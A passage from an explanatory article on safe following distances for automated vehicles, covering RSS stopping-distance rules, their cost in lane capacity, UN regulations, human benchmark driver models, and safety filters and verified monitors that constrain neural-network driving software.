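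Leaving enough distance to stop safely if the driver ahead brakes at 1 g for a child reduces the lane's capacity by about a fifth, while leaving enough for the car ahead to stop instantly reduces it by nearly three fifths.

The loss also depends on speed. Under the standing-obstacle rule, the time each car takes to pass a point is

ρ + v/2a + car length/v

The middle term grows with speed and the last one shrinks. Their sum is smallest at v = √(2a × car length), which is 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) for the example car. At that speed a lane carries about 2,000 cars an hour, and going faster reduces the number. A road authority that required the full stopping distance would therefore have to slow a busy motorway to about 28 km/h to maximise its traffic flow. With the braking-leader rule, the peak is about 3,140 cars an hour at 56 km/h.

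These figures assume that every car obeys the same rule. A few cautious cars among many ordinary ones would reduce traffic flow much less. If 5% of cars kept 90 m gaps and the rest kept 43 m, the lane would carry 2,160 cars an hour instead of 2,270. Other drivers would also move into some of the long gaps, which would help the flow but make the cautious car fall back each time.

### How closely people follow

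Drivers keep much less than their full stopping distance from the car ahead. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a mean time gap of 1.42 s from recordings of motorway traffic, which is about 43 m at 30 m/s. Roughly one driver in forty keeps less than half a second, or 15 m at the same speed.

They cite driving manuals that recommend a three-second gap, more than twice the gap the average driver keeps, and German traffic law, which treats anything below 0.9 s as endangering others. At 30 m/s, three seconds is 90 m, exactly the stopping distance of the example car. The manuals therefore recommend the same gap that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic.

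The average driver is not safe by the braking-leader rule either. Liu and colleagues estimate that a surprised driver takes about 1.5 s to start braking. Even with brakes as good as the leader's, that driver needs a 45 m gap at 30 m/s but has only 43 m. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the driver hits the stopped leader at about 6 m/s (22 km/h). Drivers usually avoid this collision because leaders seldom brake that hard, and perhaps because drivers can often see past the car directly ahead.

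A self-driving car that responds in 0.5 s can follow more closely than the average person and still be safer. Behind the same lead car, the example car needs a gap of only 33.75 m, even though its brakes are weaker than those of the human driver in this example. Responding a second sooner shortens the required gap by 30 m. This is a good reason not to copy human following distances, whether they are too long or too short.

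### Fitting the numbers to recorded traffic

Choosing the parameters from recorded traffic still requires a judgment. Sidorenko and colleagues point to studies that search traffic data for reasonable RSS values, and note that badly chosen values make gaps needlessly long and waste road space. In principle, a researcher would measure how hard drivers brake and set a_L to a value they rarely exceed, but that value depends almost entirely on how often the researcher allows drivers to exceed it.

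In the recorded car-following data that Liu and colleagues use to grade their tests, only about 1% of decelerations were harder than 4 m/s². If a designer sets a_L to 4 m/s² and the example car's own braking to 6 m/s², the required gap at 30 m/s is about 1.5 m, which no one would accept. A car has to keep its distance because of the rare hard braking that this limit leaves out.

Using the hardest braking in the data instead makes the required gap depend on how long the recording lasted, since a longer one will eventually include a harder stop. Liu and colleagues calculate their upper limit for braking from an assumed friction coefficient of 0.72 on dry roads, which gives 7.06 m/s². With that value for a_L, the required gap is 26 m, although a leader on better tyres could brake harder.

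Recordings show how people drive, which may not be how the duty of care requires them to drive. If most people follow too closely, a model fitted to their behaviour will do the same. Traffic data are therefore more useful for estimating parameters that describe other drivers, such as a_L, than for deciding how much risk the self-driving car may take. Even for a_L, someone has to choose how rare a value must be before the car may ignore it.

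### Eight and a half seconds

Simulation tests of Autoware.Universe, open-source software for self-driving cars, show how cautious a real driving program can be. Liu and colleagues, who published the results in October 2026, gave the software the true positions of all other road users, so the tests left out perception errors.

In the car-following test, the lead vehicle set off from rest, held a steady speed and then braked to a stop, at rates from 0.3 to 7.0 m/s². The software's top speed was 8.3 m/s (30 km/h). There were no collisions in 120 runs, three for each of 40 versions of the test. The smallest time gap in each run's steady phase ranged from 5.5 to 9.4 s, with a median of 8.5 s. On the testers' scale, any gap above 3 s is in the most cautious class.

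At 8.3 m/s the example car needs just under 10 m to stop, a time gap of 1.2 s. The software kept about seven times the gap it would need if the car ahead could stop instantly. At that speed, a lane of cars keeping the software's gap would carry fewer than 400 an hour.

The long gaps did not make the software safe in general. It failed 8 of the 14 skills tested, where a single collision counted as failure. It hit a pedestrian who stepped out away from a crossing in 79% of runs. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, it did not steer away and collided in 71% of runs. A separate test in simulated town traffic produced about three crashes per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the rate of human drivers. Liu and colleagues add that open-source programs may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

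A designer could shorten the following gap to 3 s with little or no loss of safety behind the vehicle ahead. The failures involved road users who were not both ahead of the car and moving in the same direction, so no following distance would have prevented them.

### What a yes-or-no criterion hides

The software passed both when it was extremely cautious and when it had near misses. It passed when following 8.5 s behind the car ahead, as it would have at 1.5 s. It also passed a test in which a car drifted into its lane from the next one. It had no collisions in 108 runs of that test, but in 55 of them the gap shrank so much that the testers put the run in their most aggressive class.

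The stopping-distance rule has the same weakness. Under the braking-leader rule, the example car is safe at 34 m and unsafe at 33 m, and it is just as unsafe at 5 m. The consequences differ a great deal. If a car is a distance s short of what it needs to stop, and the obstacle is standing still when they meet, the impact speed is

√(2as)

A shortfall of 2 m in stopping distance gives an impact speed of 4.9 m/s (18 km/h), and a shortfall of 10 m gives 11 m/s (39 km/h). The first missing metres add the most speed, but every missing metre adds the same amount of crash energy, because the brakes would have removed that amount over each metre.

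Behind a leader that is still moving, the pattern is different. The next table starts both cars at 30 m/s in the right-hand column and gives the closing speed at impact when the leader brakes at 8 m/s²:

| Shortfall | Standing obstacle | Braking leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 4.9 m/s | 4.9 m/s |
| 10 m | 11.0 m/s | 10.3 m/s |
| 20 m | 15.5 m/s | 8.2 m/s |
| 30 m | 19.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s |

Once the shortfall reaches about 9 m, increasing it further makes the first impact gentler, because the cars touch earlier, when their speeds differ less. In the last row, where the gap is 3.75 m, they touch about a second after the leader brakes.

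Tailgating is still dangerous. The two cars are travelling at more than 20 m/s when they touch, and either driver may lose control. Close followers also crash far more often. At a gap of 13.75 m, the cars collide if the leader brakes harder than about 5.9 m/s², while at 33.75 m it takes more than 8 m/s². A measure of risk would have to combine how often leaders brake that hard with how bad the resulting crash is, and the yes-or-no rule includes neither.

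A rule with a single limit is still practical, because an engineer can prove that a car never crosses the limit and an inspector can check the proof. But it is a mistake to use the rule to measure how dangerous a car is, for instance by counting the seconds it spends in violation. A car that is 1 m short of the required distance for ten seconds would then look ten times worse than one that is 20 m short for one second.

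### Distances in UN Regulation No. 157

Regulators have fixed a few of these numbers. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, whose cut-in threshold uses the constant-speed rule, also has a table of minimum following distances for speeds up to 60 km/h. For a car, the time gap rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h. Three of its values compare with the running example's braking and response as follows:

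| Speed | Regulation's minimum | Needed if the leader brakes at 8 m/s² | Needed if the leader stops dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6.7 m | 3.4 m | 5.4 m |
| 40 km/h | 15.6 m | 8.1 m | 15.8 m |
| 60 km/h | 26.7 m | 14.1 m | 31.5 m |

In slow traffic, the regulation requires about twice the distance that the braking-leader rule does. Up to almost 40 km/h, that distance would keep the example car from hitting the leader even if the leader stopped instantly. At 60 km/h, the car would be 4.8 m short and would hit the leader at 7.6 m/s (27 km/h). Buses and lorries have to keep longer gaps, up to 2.4 s, or 40 m, at 60 km/h.

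The table ends at 60 km/h. Above that, the system has to follow the rules of the country it is driving in, so there is no common minimum gap for the speeds at which a short gap does the most damage. If a designer used Germany's 0.9 s as the minimum, the example car would travel 27 m behind the leader at 30 m/s, which is 6.75 m less than it needs. If the leader braked at 8 m/s², the car would hit it at 9 m/s (32 km/h).

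At these speeds, a self-driving car must still avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can. This is worded as a braking-leader rule, but the text gives no value for full braking, so the manufacturer has to find out how hard other cars can brake.

At a 2021 meeting of the UN working group, the Korean expert explained that traffic rules governed the regulation's time gaps and that its decelerations came from the UN's brake regulation for passenger cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), a page on a website that collects documents on vehicle rules. Neither the traffic rules nor the brake regulation was an estimate of how often drivers brake hard or how much risk is acceptable.

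The regulation is more explicit about drivers behind. When the system changes lanes, it must not force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3 m/s². It may assume that the driver starts braking 1.4 s after the lane change begins, or 0.4 s after if the system's car has first moved visibly sideways in its lane for at least a second. The gap between the two cars must never fall below the distance the system's car travels in one second. If the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the system must assume that one is approaching from just beyond their range, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

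Here the drafters have decided what one may expect of other drivers, including how much they speed. They chose a form of the constant-speed rule. Suppose the system's car changes lanes at 30 m/s in front of a car doing 35 m/s. The gap shrinks by 7 m before the driver behind brakes and by 4.2 m while that driver slows down, and 30 m must remain, for a total of about 41 m. For the same speeds, the braking-leader rule gave 98 m, with a response time of 1.5 s and braking at 6 m/s². The shorter distance is enough as long as the system's car does not have to brake hard just after changing lanes.

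### Two "competent and careful" drivers

The regulation also has a general standard for questions its specific clauses do not settle. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation provides two computer models of a "competent and careful" human driver for judging what is preventable. A tester can simulate a cut-in, a cut-out or a braking lead vehicle and check whether the model driver would have avoided the crash.

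Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, describe how each model responds to a cut-in. The simpler one uses fixed thresholds:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 m from the centre of its lane without any reaction.
2. Once it has gone further, the model driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s before braking can begin.
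3. Braking starts only if the time to collision is below 2 s.
4. The deceleration then reaches 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 s.

The effective response time is 1.45 s, counting half of the braking build-up. If a driver with this response time followed a leader at 30 m/s and the leader braked at 8 m/s², the driver would need a gap of 46 m to avoid a collision, which is more than the average person keeps.

The second model, the *fuzzy safety model*, replaces the yes-or-no criterion with two scores between 0 and 1, computed from the predicted paths of both cars. The first score rises when the driver is no longer driving defensively, and the model brakes in proportion to it, up to 4 m/s². The second rises when a crash is imminent and allows braking of up to 6 m/s².

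The regulation describes both models with the same phrase, but they behave very differently. In cut-in simulations by Alms and colleagues, the threshold model collided in 25% of runs at low speeds and 27% at high speeds, while the fuzzy model collided in 6% and 12%. Many crashes would therefore count as unpreventable under the threshold model but preventable under the fuzzy model.

Olleja and colleagues tested the models on 38 real near-crashes from a large American study that filmed volunteers' everyday driving. In each, a slower car cut in and the driver braked and avoided a collision. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements, removed the driver's braking so that their car kept its speed, and let each model take over.

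| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked later than the real driver | 27 of 38 | 10 of 38 |
| Braked earlier | 7 of 38 | 28 of 38 |
| Never braked | 4 of 38 | 0 |
| Median difference from the driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision. The threshold model prevented all but three of these, and all three involved a car that moved sideways quickly. The model ignores sideways speed, and its reaction time is the same however urgent the situation. The fuzzy model was sometimes too cautious. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and once it reacted to a car two lanes away.

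Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is not competent and careful, and that the second seems overly careful. The way the events were chosen weakens both conclusions somewhat. Every driver in the sample had avoided the crash, so the models were held to a higher standard than drivers in general would set. The original study also found its near-crashes by looking for signs such as hard braking, so it would rarely have picked up drivers who noticed the other car early and eased off gently. The fuzzy model may seem overly careful partly because the sample has so few of these drivers.

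In an approval test, a benchmark that reacts too late treats crashes as unavoidable when a good driver would have avoided them, so a poor system can pass. One that reacts too early can treat a crash as preventable when no person could have prevented it, which makes the test stricter than its wording. Olleja and colleagues want regulators to check benchmark models against both crashes and near-crashes before relying on them.

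### A list of assumptions and a brake test

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the international engineers' association IEEE, lists the behaviours of other road users that a safety model must make assumptions about in common situations, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. Jack Weast of Intel, who had worked with Koopman on correcting the RSS formula, chaired the group that wrote it. The standard leaves the values to its users, so two companies can both comply while one assumes 6 m/s² and the other 9 m/s², but each must state its assumption.

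In 2024 the US regulator NHTSA issued an emergency braking standard, No. 127, that would require new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, starting in September 2029. The main carmakers' association sued in January 2025 to overturn it.

As issued, the standard tests whether a car can stop in an emergency but sets no minimum following distance. To pass such a test at 62 mph (27.7 m/s), the example car would have to recognise a stationary vehicle at least 78 m away, because it needs that distance to stop. A car can pass and still follow half a second behind the vehicle ahead in ordinary traffic, as some human drivers do.

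### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the basic standard is that the system must pose no unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep reporting on their vehicles after launch.

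The package consists of a regulation for countries that approve vehicle types under a 1958 treaty and a parallel *global technical regulation* that other countries can use as a basis for their own rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the second text and reports that the United States planned to publish the draft for public comment and that China was drafting a more detailed national regulation on the same basis.

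UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but the process is longer for the treaty regulation, No. 185. According to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless countries object within six months of the notice, so it cannot be adopted before late January 2027.

The new rules take a different approach from the table in Regulation No. 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

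Under that approach, a manufacturer that uses a braking-leader rule would have to defend its own value of a_L with brake data, traffic records and an account of what happens when a leader brakes harder than that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for nearly the opposite. They wanted regulators to settle the assumptions so that engineers could prove the rest. A safety case can cover impact speeds, road conditions and rare events, which a single distance cannot, but two approval authorities may judge the same gap differently.

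The drafters have been working on this second problem. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document, submitted for the forum's November session, that is meant to get manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies to apply the rules in the same way. It covers normal driving, critical situations and failures.

Too much caution can also count against a system. The draft regulation has a paragraph on unreasonable disruption to traffic, and in April 2026 Britain proposed clearer guidance on it (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under the proposed wording, a self-driving car may still join a motorway from a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait to turn across oncoming traffic, even though other drivers must adjust their speed. A car that stays eight and a half seconds behind every vehicle it follows would be harder to defend.

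## The rule as a check on learned driving software

Much of today's driving software consists of neural networks, which learn from recorded or simulated driving instead of following rules that engineers wrote. In an *end-to-end* system, a single network turns sensor data into steering and braking commands. It can drive well on average and still run a red light, and nobody can tell from its millions of parameters when it will. Fulton and Platzer argued in *Safe AI for CPS*, an early paper on proving the safety of machines run by learned software, that testing alone could not make such systems safe.

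A stopping-distance rule can be written in one line, and an engineer can prove what follows from it. Designers can therefore let a neural network drive and place a guard that enforces the rule between the network's commands and the brakes, so that the proof has to cover only the guard.

Companies use this arrangement too. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer that checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar. The article names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that rely on end-to-end networks, and notes that Waymo's preferred standards also favour its own head start. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises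 the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes a driver-assistance system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA that pairs an end-to-end network with a conventionally programmed safety system. None of these descriptions includes a distance formula, so the details have to come from research papers.

### Switching to the brakes

The simplest guard is a switch. Many times a second, it does the following:

1. It receives the network's command.
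2. It computes the required gap from the measured speeds.
3. If the actual gap is at least that long, it passes the command on.
4. If not, it ignores the command and brakes at a or more until the gap is safe again.

This is the proper response of RSS, carried out by a separate program.

Simply switching between the network and the guard gives a rough ride. Suppose a car follows another 40 m behind, both at 30 m/s, and the network accelerates the rear car at 1 m/s². The required gap starts at 33.75 m and grows with speed, and after about a second the actual gap is too short. (These figures leave out the small allowance for accelerating during the response time.) The guard brakes at 6 m/s², which shortens the required gap by more than 30 m every second, so the gap is safe again at the next check, 0.05 s later. The network then accelerates again, and a quarter of a second later the guard brakes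 again. In this calculation, the car brakes at full force about three times a second. Designers can avoid this by keeping the brakes on for longer or by making the guard intervene gradually.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three more general methods of this kind. They rely on a prepared backup manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, and intervene when the network's next command could leave the car unable to carry it out.

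### Filtering the command

A filter changes the network's command only as much as necessary. It works with the margin, the actual gap minus the required gap:

h = d − (ρv + v²/2a − v_L²/2a_L)

Let u be the own car's acceleration, negative when it brakes. The filter has to know how fast h can fall for each possible u:

1. Assume the worst, that the leader is braking at a_L right now. The point where it will stop then stays fixed, and the own car approaches that point at speed v.
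2. Accelerating at u also lengthens the own car's stopping distance, by (ρ + v/a)u every second. At 30 m/s, this is 5.5 m per second for each 1 m/s² of acceleration.
3. In the worst case, h therefore changes at a rate of −v − (ρ + v/a)u.
4. The filter allows h to fall by at most γh per second, where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. The permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does, so h never becomes negative.

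The filter then solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

minimise (u − u_net)² subject to u ≤ (γh − v)/(ρ + v/a) and u ≥ −a

Here u_net is the network's command. With both cars at 30 m/s, γ = 5 per second and a network that commands +1 m/s², one step gives:

| Gap | Margin h | Highest permitted u | Command sent to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 16.25 m | +9.3 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.25 m | +0.2 m/s² | +0.2 m/s² |
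| 37 m | 3.25 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 33.75 m | 0 m | −5.5 m/s² | −5.5 m/s² |

At 50 m the filter passes the network's command unchanged, and at shorter distances it changes the command to progressively harder braking. While h is positive or zero, the limit never requires braking harder than 6 m/s², so the car can always brake hard enough to meet it. However, behind a lead car moving at constant speed, the car settles at a distance of 39.75 m, 6 m further back than the formula requires.

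The method comes from cruise control, where Ames and colleagues used it in 2014 to enforce a safe set. A later paper, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, treats the distance rule as a hard constraint and the driver's chosen speed as a soft one, which the software may miss with a penalty. If a network's command replaces the chosen speed, the same controller can keep the network's driving within the distance rule. The paper reshapes the safe set so that a permitted command always exists within the braking limits, but it does not prove that the resulting command varies smoothly once those limits apply.

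### Speed caps for an end-to-end driver

In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues published a guard for TFv6, an end-to-end network that drives in the CARLA simulator. The guard leaves the network's parameters unchanged and applies five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed.

The obstacle rule draws a corridor around the network's planned path and ignores everything outside it, so that parked cars at the kerb do not trigger the brakes. For an obstacle inside the corridor, it computes a braking-leader distance and from that the highest speed at which the car can still stop. The other rules that limit speed compute their caps more directly. The guard compares the cap with the actual speed to get a limit on throttle and brake, and picks the permitted command nearest to the network's. Each rule limits either steering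 or throttle and brake, so the guard in effect applies the strictest limit on each.

The tests used 100 pairs of short routes with rare hazards. Both routes in a pair had the same hazard, but one had familiar objects and layouts and the other had unfamiliar ones. The driving score measures progress, reduced for each infraction, and the success rate is the share of routes the car completed without infractions.

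| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |

The guard helped where the network was out of its depth and cost a little where it already drove well. In the unfamiliar scenes, it stopped the car in front of a wall painted to look like open road. The infractions show what changed:

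| Share of routes | No guard | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Hit part of the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Hit a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The braking-leader formula is meant to prevent collisions with vehicles, but these fell the least. With three runs per route, they occurred in about 14 of 300 runs without the guard and 10 with it, a difference that could be chance. The comparison is also loose, because the figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard and the others from the researchers' own runs. With the guard, nearly one route in five still failed, and more cars ran out of time.

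The formula for the caps does not by itself make the corrections safe by construction, as Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call them. A car at 30 m/s, 75 m from a stop line, is exactly at its cap if a is 6 m/s². The formula assumes that the car brakes at 6 m/s² from that moment, but the guard brakes in proportion to the excess speed, which is still zero. The car coasts past the last point at which braking at 6 m/s² would be enough, and later has to brake harder. The guard relies on a distance buffer and a cautious value of a to compensate for this delay, so its safety depends on how well the designers chose them.

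### A highway driver trained behind the rule

A designer can also apply the rule during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, published in June 2026, trains networks by trial and error, with rewards for good driving. Every fraction of a second, the car chooses whether to speed up, keep its speed, slow down or change lanes. Before the car acts, the software checks whether it is a safe distance from four vehicles, the ones ahead and behind in its own lane and in the next. The software then looks up the permitted actions in a table with one row for each of the sixteen possible combinations of results.

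If the table forbids the network's first choice, a second network, trained without that action, chooses among the remaining three. If the table forbids that choice too, a third network chooses between the last two. The system has 11 networks, enough for every combination of remaining actions. This design avoids the jolts of handing control to a different kind of program.

The share of test runs without a collision, on two lanes, was:

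| System | Ordinary traffic | Other cars force their way in |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a safety check | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Takes the network's best-rated action that passes a safe-distance check | 100% | 38.0% |
| The same, with the paper's more detailed rules near lane boundaries | 100% | 87.5% |
| Full system | 100% | 92.9% |

In ordinary traffic, the simple check prevented every collision. When cars cut in, results ranged from 38% to 92.9% across systems that all checked safe distances. This range suggests that passing the check did not guarantee safety in these scenes, and that it mattered which of the permitted actions the network chose. On roads with more lanes, the full system had no collisions in ordinary traffic but collided in 13.4% of runs with forced cut-ins.

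The tests were also easier than motorway driving. The car never exceeded 10 m/s, a speed from which the example car can stop within 13.3 m, and the simulator gave it the exact positions of other vehicles. When no vehicle is in range ahead, the software assumes that one is 50 m away and driving at the speed limit. This is harmless at 10 m/s, but a car at 30 m/s that met a stationary lorry 50 m ahead would need 90 m to stop.

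### When no permitted command is safe

A filter's optimisation problem may have no solution. If a car cuts in 20 m ahead of the example car, with both at 30 m/s, h is −13.75 m and the acceleration limit becomes −18 m/s². No car can brake that hard, so the software needs a fixed fallback, and full braking is the natural choice.

The highway system's table also protects the gap behind the car. If the vehicles ahead and behind are both too close and the car cannot change lanes, it may only keep its present speed. Suppose this happens to the example car when it is 20 m behind a leader that starts braking at 8 m/s². If the tailgater stays too close, the car continues at 30 m/s and hits the leader at a relative speed of 18 m/s (64 km/h). Braking at 6 m/s² after 0.5 s would have reduced this to 9.6 m/s. Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for keeping the rear gap, so a short gap there never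 forbids braking.

The guard for TFv6 can always brake, but stopping is not always safe. When the network plans a path into the oncoming lane, the guard stops the car there and waits until time runs out. Its formula for oncoming traffic is the constant-speed rule, which gives the distance needed to bring the closing speed to zero. For two cars approaching each other at 10 m/s each, this is 33 m at 6 m/s², plus an allowance for the delay. But if the other car keeps its speed, the closing speed reaches zero only when the guarded car is reversing at 10 m/s. The guarded car actually stops after 8.3 m, and the other driver must then avoid the collision. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that the guard cannot produce a safe path if the network does not propose one.

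Constraints that are reasonable separately can also conflict. On a wet road with μ = 0.5, the tyres can supply a total acceleration of 4.9 m/s². A car can steer at 3 m/s² or brake at 4.5 m/s², but doing both at once needs 5.4 m/s². The TFv6 guard limits braking and steering separately, so it can permit combinations that exceed the available grip. A filter could enforce the combined limit, but then there may be no command that satisfies both a distance rule that requires braking and a lane rule that requires steering.

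A designer needs a guarantee, called *recursive feasibility*, that after any permitted command, at least one permitted command will be available at the next step. In the single-lane filter above, full braking provides this guarantee. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) covers the harder case of several cars that learn to drive together.

### A proof checked by machine

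Even a short formula can contain a mistake that is easy to miss, such as the mid-braking case missing from RSS. *Slow Down, Move Over* guards against such mistakes with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems in which a computer controls continuous motion. The model is a loop in which the cars choose accelerations that RSS permits, move for a while and choose again.

The proof relies on the fact that, in every round, the following car braking at a would stop no farther along than the leader braking at a_L. The prover checks every step. A second theorem shows that this is the shortest safe distance, because with any smaller gap some permitted behaviour ends in a crash.

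The paper then carries the result over to code in two stages:

1. The designer picks one specific controller and proves that all its choices lie within the range the model permits.
2. A translator turns that controller into Python, with a proof that the Python program reaches only states that the model can reach.

The second proof treats the computer's numbers as exact, although real computers round them. The model leaves out tyre friction, and the paper leaves the rule for sideways distances to later work.

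The same tool derives a *monitor* from the model, a short test that compares the situation before and after each decision and raises an alarm if the model does not allow the change. In simulation, the monitor detected a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to brake. Braking at the alarm would have prevented the crash that followed. In the running example, the own car starts from the required gap of 39.1 m and accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time. If it accelerates for one more 0.5 s step before braking, it hits a leader that brakes at 8 m/s², with an impact speed of 15 m/s (55 km/h).

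The monitor also raises an alarm if the lead car's acceleration leaves the assumed range. The alarm signals to the software that the proof no longer applies, but it does not shorten the following car's stopping distance.

### What the guard can see

A proof of this kind is about a model, and it applies to the real car only if the brakes, grip and measurements match the model's assumptions. With learned software, the measurements are the hardest of these to get right, because the convenient source for them is the output of the network that the guard is meant to check.

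Suppose a network misses one obstacle in 10,000. If a guard with its own sensors and software misses one in 100, independently of the network, both would miss one obstacle in a million. If the guard instead relies on the network's list of objects, one in 10,000 would still go undetected, the same as with no guard. In Tempe, Uber's software never had the pedestrian's speed, so a guard that used the same data would have lacked it too.

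The TFv6 guard takes its object detections and the planned path from the network. It also uses radar, which can detect solid objects the network has not recognised, such as animals and debris. But it uses the network's path to decide which radar returns matter. If the network plans a path around an obstacle, the guard narrows its corridor and defers to the plan.

Waymo calls its checking layer independent. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the safety check is possible because the large model behind the driving software produces objects and road elements in a structured form. The check is therefore separate from the choice of path, but apparently not entirely separate from the perception used to choose it. NVIDIA says its safety system has its own certified software for both perception and planning. That removes one shared source of error, but glare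 can still affect both programs if they use the same camera.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) makes the filter stricter as the network's confidence falls. In preliminary tests with small race cars, it matched the lap times of the loosest fixed filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest one in unfamiliar ones. It protects least well when the network is confident and wrong, because the filter is then at its loosest.

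### The dispute over "provably safe"

In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, Manheim (2024) argued that designers could build a provably safe car in layers. Verified code would run at the lowest layer, engineers would establish failure rates for the sensors, and RSS would define safe driving. A simple verified program would then restrict the neural network's actions. Manheim wrote in the original post that cars following the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong.

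One commenter called this a "total misrepresentation" of RSS, arguing that the proof covers a simplified world and that the whole difficulty is applying it to real roads. The road might be slipperier than the software estimates, or the software might misread the road's layout even when every sensor works. Manheim replied that RSS shows how not to *cause* accidents, and changed "have" to "cause" in the post. On this view, slippery roads are a problem for ordinary reliability engineering. The commenter also rejected the narrower claim, because a car with false assumptions about pedestrians could follow the rules and still drive recklessly near them.

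RSS makes the same distinction between being in an accident and causing one, but that does not resolve the problem of grip. A car that hits the car ahead because its software overestimated μ has caused the crash, even if its sensors worked perfectly.

Another commenter expected the guard either to restrict the network so much that the car could not drive well or to permit actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that within a lane the guard mostly has to limit speed, which is easy to check. The TFv6 results partly support both views. The guard raised the success rate in unfamiliar scenes without ruining the driving, but more cars ran out of time and some collisions still occurred.

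The computer scientist Tom Dietterich made the most general objection: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". A proof would require the car's software to quantify what its model of the world might leave out, including toddlers, kangaroos and vehicles that nobody has invented yet. Dietterich added that safety depends on the organisation that maintains the cars, and can decline with budget cuts and staff turnover.

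Dietterich proposed the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", with the assumptions stated openly and progress measured by how far engineers can reduce them. Manheim agreed and added the words to the title. By that measure, a translator proven correct removes an assumption about the code, and a guard with its own radar weakens one about perception, but neither addresses the assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake.
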